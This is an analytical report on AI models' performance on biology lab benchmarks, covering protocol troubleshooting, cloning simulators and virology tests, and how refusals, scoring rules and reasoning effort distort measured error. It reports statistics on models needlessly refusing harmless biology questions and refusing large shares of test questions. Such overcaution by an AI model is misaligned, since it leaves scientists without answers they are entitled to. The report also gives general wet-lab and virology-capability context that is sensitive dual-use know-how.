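| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 60.5% |

Claude Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by 16.1 points at extending protocols but by only 1.5 points at fixing them, where it came slightly behind Sonnet 5. Evidently, a model can get much better at extending protocols without getting much better at fixing them, just as it can be better at naming an error than at fixing it.

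Anthropic has not released the tests, and its account does not include human scores or the number of questions. This makes it hard to explain why Claude Opus 5 scored 78.4% on one Benchling test and 59.2% on another, BenchBench-Protocol. The second test may have harder tasks or stricter rubrics, and the model had different tools in the two tests.

### Partial credit for a plan that would fail

OpenAI's *LifeSciBench*, published in June 2026, shows how much the choice of score can matter. Liu, Ho and colleagues (a different team from BioProBench's) collected 750 research tasks from 173 scientists with industry experience. One of the seven task categories is design and optimisation, which includes designing protocols, molecules and DNA constructs. The rubrics have an average of 25 points to check per task.

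GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model specialised in biology, did best of the five models tested. It earned 57.6% of the available credit on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks, with a pass requiring at least 70% of the credit. On 109 tasks, it averaged at least half the credit but passed less than a fifth of the time. Design and data analysis together made up 60.9% of the tasks that even the best model rarely passed. There is no separate score for protocols.

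A plan that passes may still not work. In one published example, the task is to plan how to join three pieces of DNA in a fixed order and insert them into a larger one, using a method called Golden Gate assembly. An enzyme leaves a short single-stranded end on each piece, and two pieces join properly only if their ends match. Under the rubric, a plan loses 6 points out of 100 for a wrong end on one primer. A plan with only that mistake could score 94% and pass, even though the pieces would not fit together.

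### Simulating a cloning plan

Cloning is one of the few kinds of experiment in which a computer can check much of the plan. To clone DNA, biologists insert a piece of it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they grow. For a yeast gene, for example, a biologist could add a cutting site to each primer, copy the gene by PCR, cut the product and the plasmid with the same enzymes, and join the two.

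DNA is a sequence written in four letters, and each of these enzymes cuts at a known sequence, so a program can work out which pieces each step should produce. If the gene has a cutting site in the middle, the program will cut the gene there, as the enzyme would in the tube.

#### CloningQA

CloningQA, part of LABBench2, uses this approach. The model has to design or choose the DNA and enzymes, then write every step in a simple formal language that a program can read. The program checks individual parts, such as the primers, and runs the whole plan.

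This task is much more demanding than the cloning questions in the original LAB-Bench, which were multiple choice and each covered one aspect of an experiment. Models had already passed the human score on those questions. Laurent and colleagues found that tools, probably the ability to run code, substantially improved results on CloningQA. Models did very poorly when they had to find the DNA sequences themselves. CloningQA has only 14 tasks, each worth about seven percentage points, so it cannot separate models of similar ability.

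#### BenchBench-Cloning

In October 2026 Benchling released a larger test of the same kind, *BenchBench-Cloning*. Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026) took 50 planning tasks from scientists' laboratory notebooks and built a simulator that supports 42 operations. The model receives a request for a particular plasmid, up to eight starting plasmids, notes on the materials, and software for analysing DNA and designing primers, and it has up to two hours.

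A plan passes only if every operation is valid and the final tube contains one product with exactly the right sequence. It does not have to follow the scientist's route. In another 15 tasks, based largely on published research, the model receives a scientific aim and must work out which pieces of DNA the experiment needs.

GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 27.0% of its planning attempts and 42.7% of its design attempts, or 30.6% overall. The other seven models scored between 8.6% and 22.2% overall. Gemini 4 Argon refused 104 of its 500 planning attempts. Excluding those refusals, its planning pass rate would have been about 19% instead of 15.2%.

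Repeated attempts helped a great deal. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 of the 50 planning tasks at least once in ten tries, but never solved the other 14. Repetition is more useful with a simulator than with a rubric, because a scientist who knows the desired sequence can simulate ten plans and keep one that works. Ten plans from GPT-6 Astra cost about $21, while a scientist may discover a cloning mistake only after days or weeks of work.

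The eight models made 3,450 failed attempts at the planning tasks. The table shows the first problem that stopped each one.

| First problem | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable primers | 70% |
| No single product in the final tube | 17% |
| No plan submitted | 5% |
| Another laboratory step failed | 3% |
| Plan not readable by the simulator | 3% |
| Wrong final sequence | 1% |

Because the simulator stops at the first problem, a plan with bad primers may also have had later mistakes. Primer errors also come up more often in plans that rely on PCR. Some of the rejected plans might have worked. For example, a simulator needs a fixed limit on the difference between two primers' annealing temperatures, but a pair just outside that limit may still produce some DNA in a real tube. A plan that passes can still fail in the lab because of an old enzyme or careless handling.

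### Recurring faults

#### Missing the effects on other steps

In BenchBench-Cloning, models often chose primers that were suitable individually but not as a pair. Both primers share one tube and one annealing temperature, so the reaction may fail if they stick to each other or if one needs a much higher temperature than the other, even though each matches the right stretch of DNA.

Models also overlooked other ways the DNA could join. If the two ends of a cut plasmid match, the ring can close again without the new gene. Biologists usually prevent this by removing the phosphate groups that the joining enzyme needs, but some plans left out this step. In other plans, the models assumed that a gene would go in facing the right way, even though the ends allowed either direction.

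Some mistakes concerned where the materials came from. Many laboratory bacteria add small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to their DNA, and these can stop certain enzymes from cutting it. A plasmid from such bacteria may therefore stay intact even if it contains the right cutting site. Methylation was the main difficulty in 11 of the 50 planning tasks, and some models did not account for it even though the notes on the materials covered it.

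In the design tasks, models usually made the requested change but often missed a second change that the experiment needed. In one task, two related plasmids each contained an unwanted sequence that bacteria would use to switch on a gene. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol repaired the first plasmid in every attempt, but no model repaired the second.

Another task was about whether cells keep reading a gene past a stop signal. Of the 39 sets of DNA constructs that the models submitted, 38 contained the same four correctly built constructs. None contained the fifth, a control to show whether the cells had instead stopped and started again, although several models mentioned this possibility in their explanations.

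More thorough planning can make a model's answer worse. One task required the smallest set of constructs that would settle a question. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol submitted eight in every attempt, while most other models submitted the four that were enough.

#### Inexact sequences and quantities

A single wrong letter in a DNA sequence can ruin an otherwise correct plan. On the parts of LifeSciBench that required exact sequences or chemical structures, success ranged from 46.9% for GPT-Rosalind to 18.0% for Grok 4.3. Specialising in biology apparently improved GPT-Rosalind's experimental design more than its precision. It scored about eight percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on designing experiments but almost the same on producing exact outputs.

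Software can probably make up for much of this weakness. In BenchBench-Cloning, where models could use DNA-analysis tools, about 96% of the 568 attempts that ended with a single product had exactly the right sequence. Laurent and colleagues recommend giving models specialised tools, since human biologists do not edit long sequences by hand.

Quantities can be harder to check because they depend on what is actually in the tube. On BioProBench's comprehension questions, models handled descriptions of procedures better than numerical details. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Benchling's announcement of BenchBench-Protocol, Singhal describes models that accepted a measurement without considering calibration, or treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it was not.

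The yeast PCR could lead to the same mistake. Labs often measure DNA by how much ultraviolet light it absorbs, but leftover primers and nucleotides absorb the light too. Someone who measures the tube straight after PCR will overestimate the amount of copied gene and may then add too little of it to the next reaction, even if their arithmetic is correct.

#### Choosing the likeliest cause

After a failed PCR, a model can list a dozen possible causes. An experienced biologist would also know which to check first, given the laboratory and the person doing the work. Models have little chance to learn this because published papers seldom report how often experiments fail for each reason. Singhal argues that models need to learn from the messy results of real experiments as well as the clean results in papers.

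The scores may overstate the weakness. Experts can disagree about the most likely cause, and BenchBench-Protocol has no human score, so nobody knows how often a second expert would give the rubric's answer. The model also gets only one turn, as on the Virology Capabilities Test, so it cannot request details such as whether the size markers appeared or whether the enzyme was new.

#### Plans that look right

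Failed cloning plans usually read well. Sivakumar and colleagues describe plans with correct DNA edits, plausible primers and a confident explanation, but also a mistake that only someone familiar with this kind of experiment would notice. Beginners, who are the most likely to rely on such a plan, are also the least likely to see the mistake.

Nicholas Larus-Stone, who leads Benchling's AI work, argues that models can be useful in a wet lab if they have the right software around them and a scientist to recognise obvious mistakes (Buntz, 2026, *Benchling envisions vibe coding cutting R&D app development time*). Benchling sells such software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the cloning results support it. Many of the mistakes that stopped the plans are ones that experienced biologists routinely check for, and software can check for some of them too. For example, it can test whether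 two primers stick to each other before anyone orders them. Writing a program that detects a missing control is much harder, because the controls needed depend on what the experiment is meant to find out.

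## How far measured error has fallen

On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the best model's error rate fell from 56% in April 2025 to about 39% in November 2026. On TroubleshootingBench, it fell from more than 63% in August 2025 to about 50% in 2026. Scores on open-ended ProtocolQA barely changed during 2026, and models still get more than half of its questions wrong. Some of the declines in error reflect better models, and the rest comes from changes in how companies run the tests and how often models refuse to answer.

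### Justen's study of 27 models

Lennart Justen's 2025 study is a good starting point because one researcher ran all 27 models on eight biology tests. The models were released from November 2022 to April 2025, and over that period the best score on the text-only VCT questions rose more than fourfold. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as the virologists on those questions. The best scores on ProtocolQA and on LAB-Bench's cloning questions more than doubled. On three broader tests of biological knowledge, the best models had so little room left to improve that the tests no longer distinguished between them.

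Multiples like these are a poor guide to how many mistakes remain, because accuracy can multiply many times when it starts near zero but can't double once it has passed 50%. If o3's score on the text-only questions was close to its 43.8% on the full test, a fourfold rise means that the best score at the start was about 11%. The error rate would then have fallen by a little more than a third, from about 89% to 56%. On a test where accuracy only doubles, from 35% to 70%, the error rate falls by more than half, from 65% to 30%.

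Results also depend on who runs the test. Justen listed the virology and cloning questions, but not ProtocolQA, among those on which models had overtaken experts. OpenAI had already reported 81% for o1-preview on ProtocolQA in September 2024, two percentage points above the experts. That is about two questions out of 108, so a small difference in prompts or settings could explain the disagreement.

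### Scores since 2024

Most of the measured progress on multiple-choice ProtocolQA came in a single step.

| Scores published | Model | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GPT-4o | 53% | 47% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 81% | 19% |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 76% | 24% |
| 2025 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | 79% | 21% |
| 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 79% | 21% |
| | Human experts | 79% | 21% |

With 108 questions, a score near 80% has a margin of error of seven or eight points, so the four newer models could be equally good, and the experts could be as good as any of them.

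The other three tests have more recent scores. The scores in the next table come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and from SecureBio's own testing, most recently reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The flagship model was Sol in the GPT-5.6 family and is Astra in the GPT-6 family.

| Date | Model | ProtocolQA, open-ended | Troubleshooting-Bench | VCT, run by OpenAI | VCT, run by SecureBio |
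|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | below 42% | below 36.4% | – | 43.8% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | above 48.0% | – | 52.0% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 48.0% | 55.5% | 53.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 41.4% | 48.4% | 55.8% | 57.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | 44.4% | 45.3% | 50.6% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | 34.9% | 38.6% | 49.1% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | – | about 61% |
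| | 80th-percentile expert | 54% | 36.4% | 31% | 31% |

SecureBio places Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of VCT. It also reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outscore every virologist who took the test, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second.

### Two measures of decline

Relative error reduction is the share of the old errors that has disappeared:

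relative error reduction = (old error − new error) / old error

On VCT, o3 got 56.2% of the questions wrong. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy at about 54%, or an error rate of about 46%. The error rate therefore fell by (56.2 − 46) / 56.2, or about 18%. This is a net figure, because a newer model can correct many of the older one's mistakes and still miss a few questions that the older one got right.

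Justen's study also used an expert-normalised score, which compares a model with human specialists:

expert-normalised score = (model accuracy − expert accuracy) / (1 − expert accuracy)

A model that matches the experts scores 0, a perfect model scores 1, and a model that does worse than the experts has a negative score. The virologists averaged 22.1% and o3 got 43.8%, so o3's score is (0.438 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.221), or about 0.28.

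The expert-normalised score is calculated like the relative error reduction, but with the human expert in place of the older model. So o3's score of 0.28 means it made 28% fewer mistakes than the average virologist.

| Model | VCT error rate (SecureBio) | Error reduction since o3 | Expert-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 56.2% | – | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 15% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 46% | 18% | 0.41 |
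| GPT-6 Astra | 42.2% | 25% | 0.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 39% | 31% | 0.50 |

GPT-6.2 Astra makes about half as many mistakes as the average virologist and about 70% as many as o3. The comparison with o3 is probably more useful to someone who was already using o3 in 2025.

The normalised result depends heavily on which human score is used. On open-ended ProtocolQA, GPT-5.6 Sol's normalised score is 0.03 against the median scientist's 42%, which makes it about level with that scientist, but −0.23 against the 80th-percentile score of 54%. Relative error reduction needs no human score, but it requires two models tested in the same way.

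### Changes in the tests and the models

#### Questions and scoring rules

A test's scoring can change while its name stays the same. In August 2025, OpenAI used 350 virology questions from SecureBio, which it described as multiple choice, and gave a human average of 40%. In July 2026, it again reported 350 questions, but a model now had to select every true statement and no false ones, and the human average was 22.1%. In September, it reported 322 questions, the same number as in VCT. A chart joining OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 scores would mix two scoring methods, so the table uses the o3 score from VCT's developers.

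The human baseline has changed more than the questions have. The 22.1% average and the new 31% threshold both come from 36 virologists who took VCT. Their 78th percentile score was 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Replacing a 40% average with a 31% threshold makes the same model look further ahead of the experts.

Measured error also depends on the number of attempts. For VCT, open-ended ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI reports GPT-6 Sol's average success on a single attempt. For the tacit-knowledge test, it reports a score of 79.2% based on the model's most common answer over 32 attempts. Using the most common answer removes occasional slips, so switching to it from single attempts would lower measured error even if the model stayed the same.

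#### Versions with the same name

Companies revise models before and after release, and testers sometimes get different versions. In April 2026, a pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World Class Biology, SecureBio's test of very rare expert knowledge. Three months later, the comparison score for GPT-5.5 in the GPT-5.6 card was 59.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.3%, so its error rate is 32% lower than GPT-5.5's using the April score and 21% lower using the July score.

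The April version refused 4.9% of the questions, which could account for less than three of the 6.5 points between the two figures. The rest probably comes from a later version or different settings. This gap is larger than several of the gains between successive models in the tables above, so two scores for successive models are weak evidence of a trend unless one tester ran both at about the same time.

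#### Reasoning effort

Recent models can use more or less computation on a question before they answer. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI started to chart scores against reasoning effort instead of giving one number. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* explains that the company tests capabilities at maximum effort to get an upper bound, but runs its safety tests at the lowest setting because most use is at that setting.

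The scores in the tables are therefore close to each model's best, and someone who uses a quick default setting will probably see more mistakes. GPT-5.5 Instant, which answers quickly, scored below 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, while GPT-5.5 scored above 48%. The gap between these two products of the same generation is more than 11 points, about as large as the smallest gain from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol that is consistent with their scores.

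Running a model at higher effort benefits a biologist who can wait a few minutes for an answer. But comparing an older model at low effort with a newer one at maximum effort measures the effect of the extra computation along with any gain in knowledge.

#### Search and agent software

Agent software lets a model search, run code and work through a task in many steps. It had little effect on scores in the written knowledge tests that SecureBio ran. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World Class Biology with and without Codex, OpenAI's agent software. VCT scores should depend even less on search, because the test's developers removed questions that non-experts could answer with a search engine.

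ProtocolQA is more exposed to lookup because its correct protocols are public. Liu and colleagues raised a model's score from 60% to 64% with their protocol library, which cut the error rate by 10% without changing the model. Full web access could have a larger effect unless the tester blocked the sites that hold the original protocols. FutureHouse ran the 2024 models without tools, so comparing their scores with a later score that used search would overstate the progress since then.

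#### Contamination

Scores on open-ended ProtocolQA, whose source protocols are public, stayed between 41% and 44% for OpenAI's larger models in 2026. Gains were clearer on TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols are not available online. If memorised protocols had been raising scores, ProtocolQA should have improved most.

The comparison with humans supports the same conclusion. Judging by the 80th-percentile scores, experts found TroubleshootingBench much harder than ProtocolQA. If the odds of a correct answer fell by the same factor for models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 43.5% on ProtocolQA, would have scored about 27% on TroubleshootingBench, but it scored 48.0%.

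One likely reason is that TroubleshootingBench spans four fields, and models are trained on text about all of them, while most scientists specialise in one. The graders may also differ in strictness, and different scientists took the two tests. None of these explanations depends on memorisation, and heavy memorisation of public protocols would produce the opposite pattern.

The second version of VCT is more resistant to shortcuts, meaning ways of picking the right statements without understanding the experiment. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the second version in SecureBio's tests. SecureBio measured about 61% on both for GPT-6.2 Astra. Shortcuts that worked only on the original therefore can't account for much of either model's score.

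### Refusals counted as errors

A model that refuses to answer usually gets no points, so a more cautious model can appear less capable. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, GPT-5.4 scored 65% with refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% with refusals counted as right, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Terra later scored 84.1% with refusals counted as right, so the error rate fell by about 2% under the same rule. Comparing 84.1% with GPT-5.4's 65% would give a fall of 55%, but those two scores treat refusals differently.

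#### What models know when they refuse

SecureBio's refusal-corrected score is the share of answered questions that a model got right. The results make it hard to treat a refusal as a sign of ignorance. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but SecureBio found that it did better on the rest than GPT-5.5, which answered almost everything and scored 64.7%.

Suppose GPT-5.4 got 66% of its answered questions right. With refusals counted as wrong, its score would be 43% (66% of the 65% it answered). The next model would seem to have improved by 22 points, although it was slightly less accurate on the questions it answered.

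Claude Opus 4 did something similar on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. It refused more than half of the questions, but SecureBio found it more accurate on the rest than GPT-5.5, which refused none and scored 56.2%. A model that refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the rest right would have a raw score of 30%, below the expert reference score of 33%, even though it is far more accurate than the experts when it answers.

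Leaving refusals out could make a model's corrected score too high, because the model may refuse the questions it would have found hardest. This is a particular problem for Claude Opus 4 on the pathogen test, where it answered fewer than one question in ten. The corrected score also doesn't describe what the public gets because, as SecureBio points out, it covers the questions a model answered under test conditions, and users of the released product may get more refusals.

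On some longer design tasks, SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 decline a request and then supply part of the answer. A tester has to decide whether to count such a response as a refusal, a partial answer or both.

#### Three scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI counts GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct to get a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. This makes sense for a safety assessment, where the company doesn't want to underestimate the model, but the result is not an estimate of accuracy. The outer columns of the table give OpenAI's figures. The middle column excludes refusals and was calculated by assuming that every refusal scored zero in the first column.

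| Test | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |
| Tacit-knowledge test | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |

The choice hardly changes the score on open-ended ProtocolQA, but it changes the score on TroubleshootingBench by 15 points. The model's true accuracy on TroubleshootingBench depends on which questions it refused. If it would have failed all of them, its accuracy is 48.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the refused questions were no harder than the others, its accuracy is about 57%, which would be a real advance.

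OpenAI leans towards the view that GPT-6 Astra is little more able than earlier models, and attributes the large jumps in adjusted scores mostly to safety training. It notes that the model refused noticeably more often than earlier ones on some of these tests. Safety training is a reasonable explanation for scores that rise because refusals earn points. It doesn't explain why the model also did well on the questions it answered, and only answers to the questions it refused could show why.

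#### Refusals from the user's side

For a biologist trying to work out why a gel is empty, a refusal is about as unhelpful as a wrong answer, though less harmful because it won't lead them to repeat an experiment. The raw score is therefore still informative for users, since it measures how often they would get a correct answer, whatever the reason for the failures.

The more cautious training has led the GPT-6 models to refuse a few more harmless biology questions than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, which exclude the extra safeguards around the released products, GPT-5.6 Sol needlessly refused 1.1% of such questions, compared with 2.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 3.6% for GPT-6 Sol and 4.2% for GPT-6 Luna. All four rates are below the 8.3% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

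### Saturation with half the answers wrong

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be approaching this point and is considering retiring it. That is odd, because GPT-6 Astra gives a correct answer only about half the time.

This is partly because the test is meant to inform OpenAI's decisions about safeguards, and the result no longer affects them once every new flagship passes the 36.4% threshold. The percentile ranking on VCT can no longer show improvement either. GPT-5.5 outscored all the virologists with an accuracy of 52.0%, so a model that answered everything correctly would get the same percentile.

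GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower on TroubleshootingBench than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI suggests could be due to saturation and noise. If models have really stopped improving at about 50%, there are several possible reasons. Refusals account for some of GPT-6 Astra's lost points. Some questions may have more than one defensible answer, so that a good reply gets no credit. Or models may lack the practical knowledge that the remaining questions require.

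If the errors come from problems in the answer key, the real error rate is lower than the measured one and the models don't need fixing. If they come from gaps in the models' knowledge, the test is still useful and retiring it would be a mistake. The low expert scores fit both explanations, since experts would also miss questions with a debatable key. Several specialists in exactly the right field could help settle this by answering the questions that every leading model gets wrong. If the specialists agreed with each other and with the key, the models would have a real gap in knowledge.

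The tacit-knowledge test is closer to saturation in the usual sense. GPT-6 Astra's corrected score of about 86% corresponds to roughly eight wrong answers out of 60 questions, and one disputed question can change the score by 1.7 points.

The tests remain in use for now. The evaluations listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October, include open-ended ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and a virology test with several correct statements per question.

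### Declines that survive the corrections

The evidence for a fall in errors is strongest on VCT. GPT-6 Astra's error rate is 21% below o3's if every refusal counts as a mistake, and 34% below if every refusal counts as correct. SecureBio's figures give a 25% reduction. If o3 also refused some questions, the true reduction would be somewhat smaller, but GPT-5.5 had already cut the error rate by 15% without refusing any. Scores on the second version of the test are almost the same, and web search and agent software probably had little effect.

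Progress on VCT hasn't slowed, either. The error rate fell by 15% in the year from o3 to GPT-5.5, and by about 19% in the seven months from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Two intervals are too few to show that progress is speeding up. The latest drop, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, was about three percentage points, or ten questions out of 322. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times per model, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain this drop.

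On TroubleshootingBench, GPT-6 Astra's error rate is at least 19% below o3's, again with all refusals counted as mistakes. Memorised protocols can't easily explain this drop. No model reached 36.4% in August 2025, but OpenAI's flagships since GPT-5.5 have all scored at least 48%. It is much less certain that error has fallen since GPT-5.5, because the raw scores are flat and any gain depends on how GPT-6 Astra would have answered the questions it refused.

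Results on open-ended ProtocolQA are the least encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol are within about three questions of one another, and GPT-6 Astra stays below the 54% threshold however its refusals are counted. Models have improved since August 2025, when all of them were below the median scientist's 42%, but the only certain reduction in errors is a few percent. Surprisingly, models do worse on this test, whose errors are supposed to be egregious ones in common protocols, than on the subtler mistakes in TroubleshootingBench. Strict marking against a single reference answer could be part of the reason.

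On multiple-choice ProtocolQA, the error rate fell by 56% between GPT-4o and o1-preview, based on OpenAI's own score of 57% for GPT-4o. Correcting for guesses doesn't change that percentage. But o1-preview lost about half its score when OpenAI removed the answer options. The drop therefore shows that models became much better at recognising a good fix, which is a weaker achievement than thinking of one.

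Cheaper models have improved as well. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-6 models on these tests, scored 49.1% on VCT and 38.6% on TroubleshootingBench. Both scores are higher than o3's, which were the best of any model when the tests appeared in 2025. A laboratory that can't afford a flagship model for routine questions can now use a cheaper one that makes fewer mistakes than the best model did the year before.

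Results on other biology tests are less consistent than the VCT scores. According to SecureBio results that OpenAI published, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and 67.6% on World Class Biology, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65.9% and 61.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on the pathogen test but worse on World Class Biology and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed, with no distinct step up in biological ability. The molecular biology test covers techniques that almost every laboratory uses, so most biologists would notice a change there sooner than one in virology.

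## Whether better scores lead to experiments that work

The best models make clearly fewer mistakes on virology troubleshooting questions than they did in 2025. Biologists want experiments that work, and no written test measures whether they do. A lower error rate should help, but how much depends on the length of the experiment, whether the same mistake recurs on the next attempt, and who carries out the advice.

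### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose an experiment has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. If *p* is the chance of getting a single step right, then

chance that the experiment works = p²⁰

Someone who fails can try again. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the experiment works 36% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in three independent tries is 1 − (1 − 0.36)³, or about 74%.

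| Chance of getting each step right | All 20 steps right | At least one success in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 74% |
| 98% | 67% | 96% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 99.9% |

If each step of a 20-step protocol has an independent 5% chance of a mistake, and any mistake ruins the experiment, the experiment fails nearly two times in three. Cutting the error rate per step to 2% almost doubles the success rate.

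VCT, the virology test, covers problems that people are likely to get stuck on, while many protocol steps are routine. A model that gets 39% of VCT questions wrong may make far fewer mistakes on ordinary steps, so a test score can't be used directly as *p*.

### Mistakes that are not independent

Mistakes tend to cluster because a model is more accurate on some techniques than others. Suppose it gets 99% of the steps right in half of its 20-step protocols and 91% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but 82% of the first group and 15% of the second would work. That is about 48% overall, compared with 36% if accuracy were 95% in every protocol.

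However, clustering makes retries less useful. With three tries, the success rate would be 99% in the first group and 39% in the second, an average of 69%. Three independent tries, each with a 48% chance of success, would give 86%.

Retrying an experiment helps least when the mistake is in the written protocol. If the yeast PCR protocol calls for 0.8 µl of magnesium chloride instead of 8 µl, the gel will be empty every time. Retrying is more likely to help after a handling error, such as forgetting to mix a tube, because the error may not happen again.

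### Learning from a failed run

A failed run is more useful if it leads to a correction. The table compares three ways of continuing after a failure in the 20-step experiment. The last row assumes that the protocol has one mistake and that the model finds and fixes it half the time, roughly the best accuracy on TroubleshootingBench.

| After a failure | First try | By the second try | By the third try |
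|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a protocol with a mistake in its text | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Make a fresh, independent attempt | 36% | 59% | 74% |
| Follow the model's diagnosis | 36% | 68% | 84% |

The estimate in the last row is optimistic, because at this error rate about two in five of the failed protocols would contain more than one mistake, and models are worse at repairing mistakes than at naming them. Still, it shows how a model that is wrong half the time could be valuable to someone who has the resources to repeat the experiment.

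Checking each step can help even more, because the person can find mistakes before the final result. If checks caught 80% of mistakes in time to redo the step, the chance of getting a step right would rise from 95% to about 98.8%, and the whole experiment would work about 79% of the time.

In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used this approach with a robot arm in a chemistry laboratory. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the arm's programs, recorded the expected result of each step, and compared it with a reading from a balance, camera or other instrument. In one task, the model found that liquid kept flowing after a pour had stopped, so it stored a rule to stop earlier. In the next two runs, a single pour hit the target in each dish. In another task, a camera image showed that a lid recorded as in the gripper was on the bench, and the arm picked it up again.

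Many steps in biology give no reading that would reveal a mistake right away. For example, a PCR tube with too little magnesium looks the same as one with enough, and the mistake only becomes visible when the product is run on a gel.

#### Whether models use the results

Studies have disagreed about whether models learn from experimental results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) describes two earlier studies of models that choose experiments in rounds. In one, the models did about equally well whatever results they received, while in the other, sufficiently capable models benefited substantially from the results. A new comparison of models with and without access to the results supports the second finding for models from several families.

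Choosing the next experiment may be harder for models than interpreting earlier ones. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, gave models the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria for the next step. Models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, a pattern similar to that on BenchBench-Protocol. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the necessary knowledge. The criteria follow what one laboratory decided, a weakness they share with BenchBench-Protocol's rubrics.

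Lab results can also be hard to interpret. A model that mistakes a gel with a faint band for an empty one will look for the wrong fault, even if it knows a lot about PCR. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of how well models interpret results in November 2026, with 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments.

### GPT-5 and a cloning method

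OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 was used to try to improve a standard cloning method by learning from real experiments. The aim was to get more correct clones from the same amount of DNA, and the experiments used a harmless test system.

For the reaction that joins the pieces of DNA, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions per round. Scientists ran them, counted the bacterial colonies and gave the best results back to the model. They tested 44 reactions over five rounds. For the step that gets the DNA into bacteria, GPT-5 made 13 proposals in a single round.

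The best joining reaction produced 2.6 times as many clones as the standard method, and the best way of getting DNA into bacteria produced 36 times as many. Together they gave a 79-fold improvement. The scientists repeated these measurements three times and confirmed the clones by sequencing.

This is good evidence that a model's suggestions can work in the lab. It is weaker evidence that the model learned from failures, because most of the gain came from proposals GPT-5 made before seeing any results. The best joining reaction came from the fifth round, after four rounds of feedback. But OpenAI did not report a comparison in which the model proposed 44 reactions without feedback, so the extra attempts alone might explain the improvement.

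Many of the early gains also shrank when the scientists retested the best eight reactions. The first screen had measured each reaction only once, and the highest of 44 noisy measurements tend to include some lucky ones. A single result at the bench, good or bad, can therefore mislead a model.

Unlike ordinary troubleshooting, the project also started with a method that already worked, and the scientists could discard any proposal that made it worse. A student running a single experiment needs the protocol to work, so it isn't enough that the best of a model's 44 ideas is excellent.

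### Model-written code on a laboratory robot

Another way to test a model's instructions is to have a robot follow them exactly. In one task from *ABC-Bench*, SecureBio's collection of biology tests for AI agents, a model writes a program for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) first scored the programs in a simulator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores in all ten runs, while nine human experts averaged 20%, losing points for mistakes in both programming and biology.

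The team then used code written by an older model, o4-mini, to run three experiments on a real robot. A person told the model where the materials were, gave it photographs of the robot's work surface and tried to run each program. If the robot's software rejected the code, the person passed the error message back to the model. All three experiments produced DNA with the expected sequence.

Three successes out of three are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. The experiments also used a commercial kit that came with the manufacturer's instructions and with DNA for showing that the kit works. The model had to turn a reliable method into code, which is easier than finding out why an unreliable one fails.

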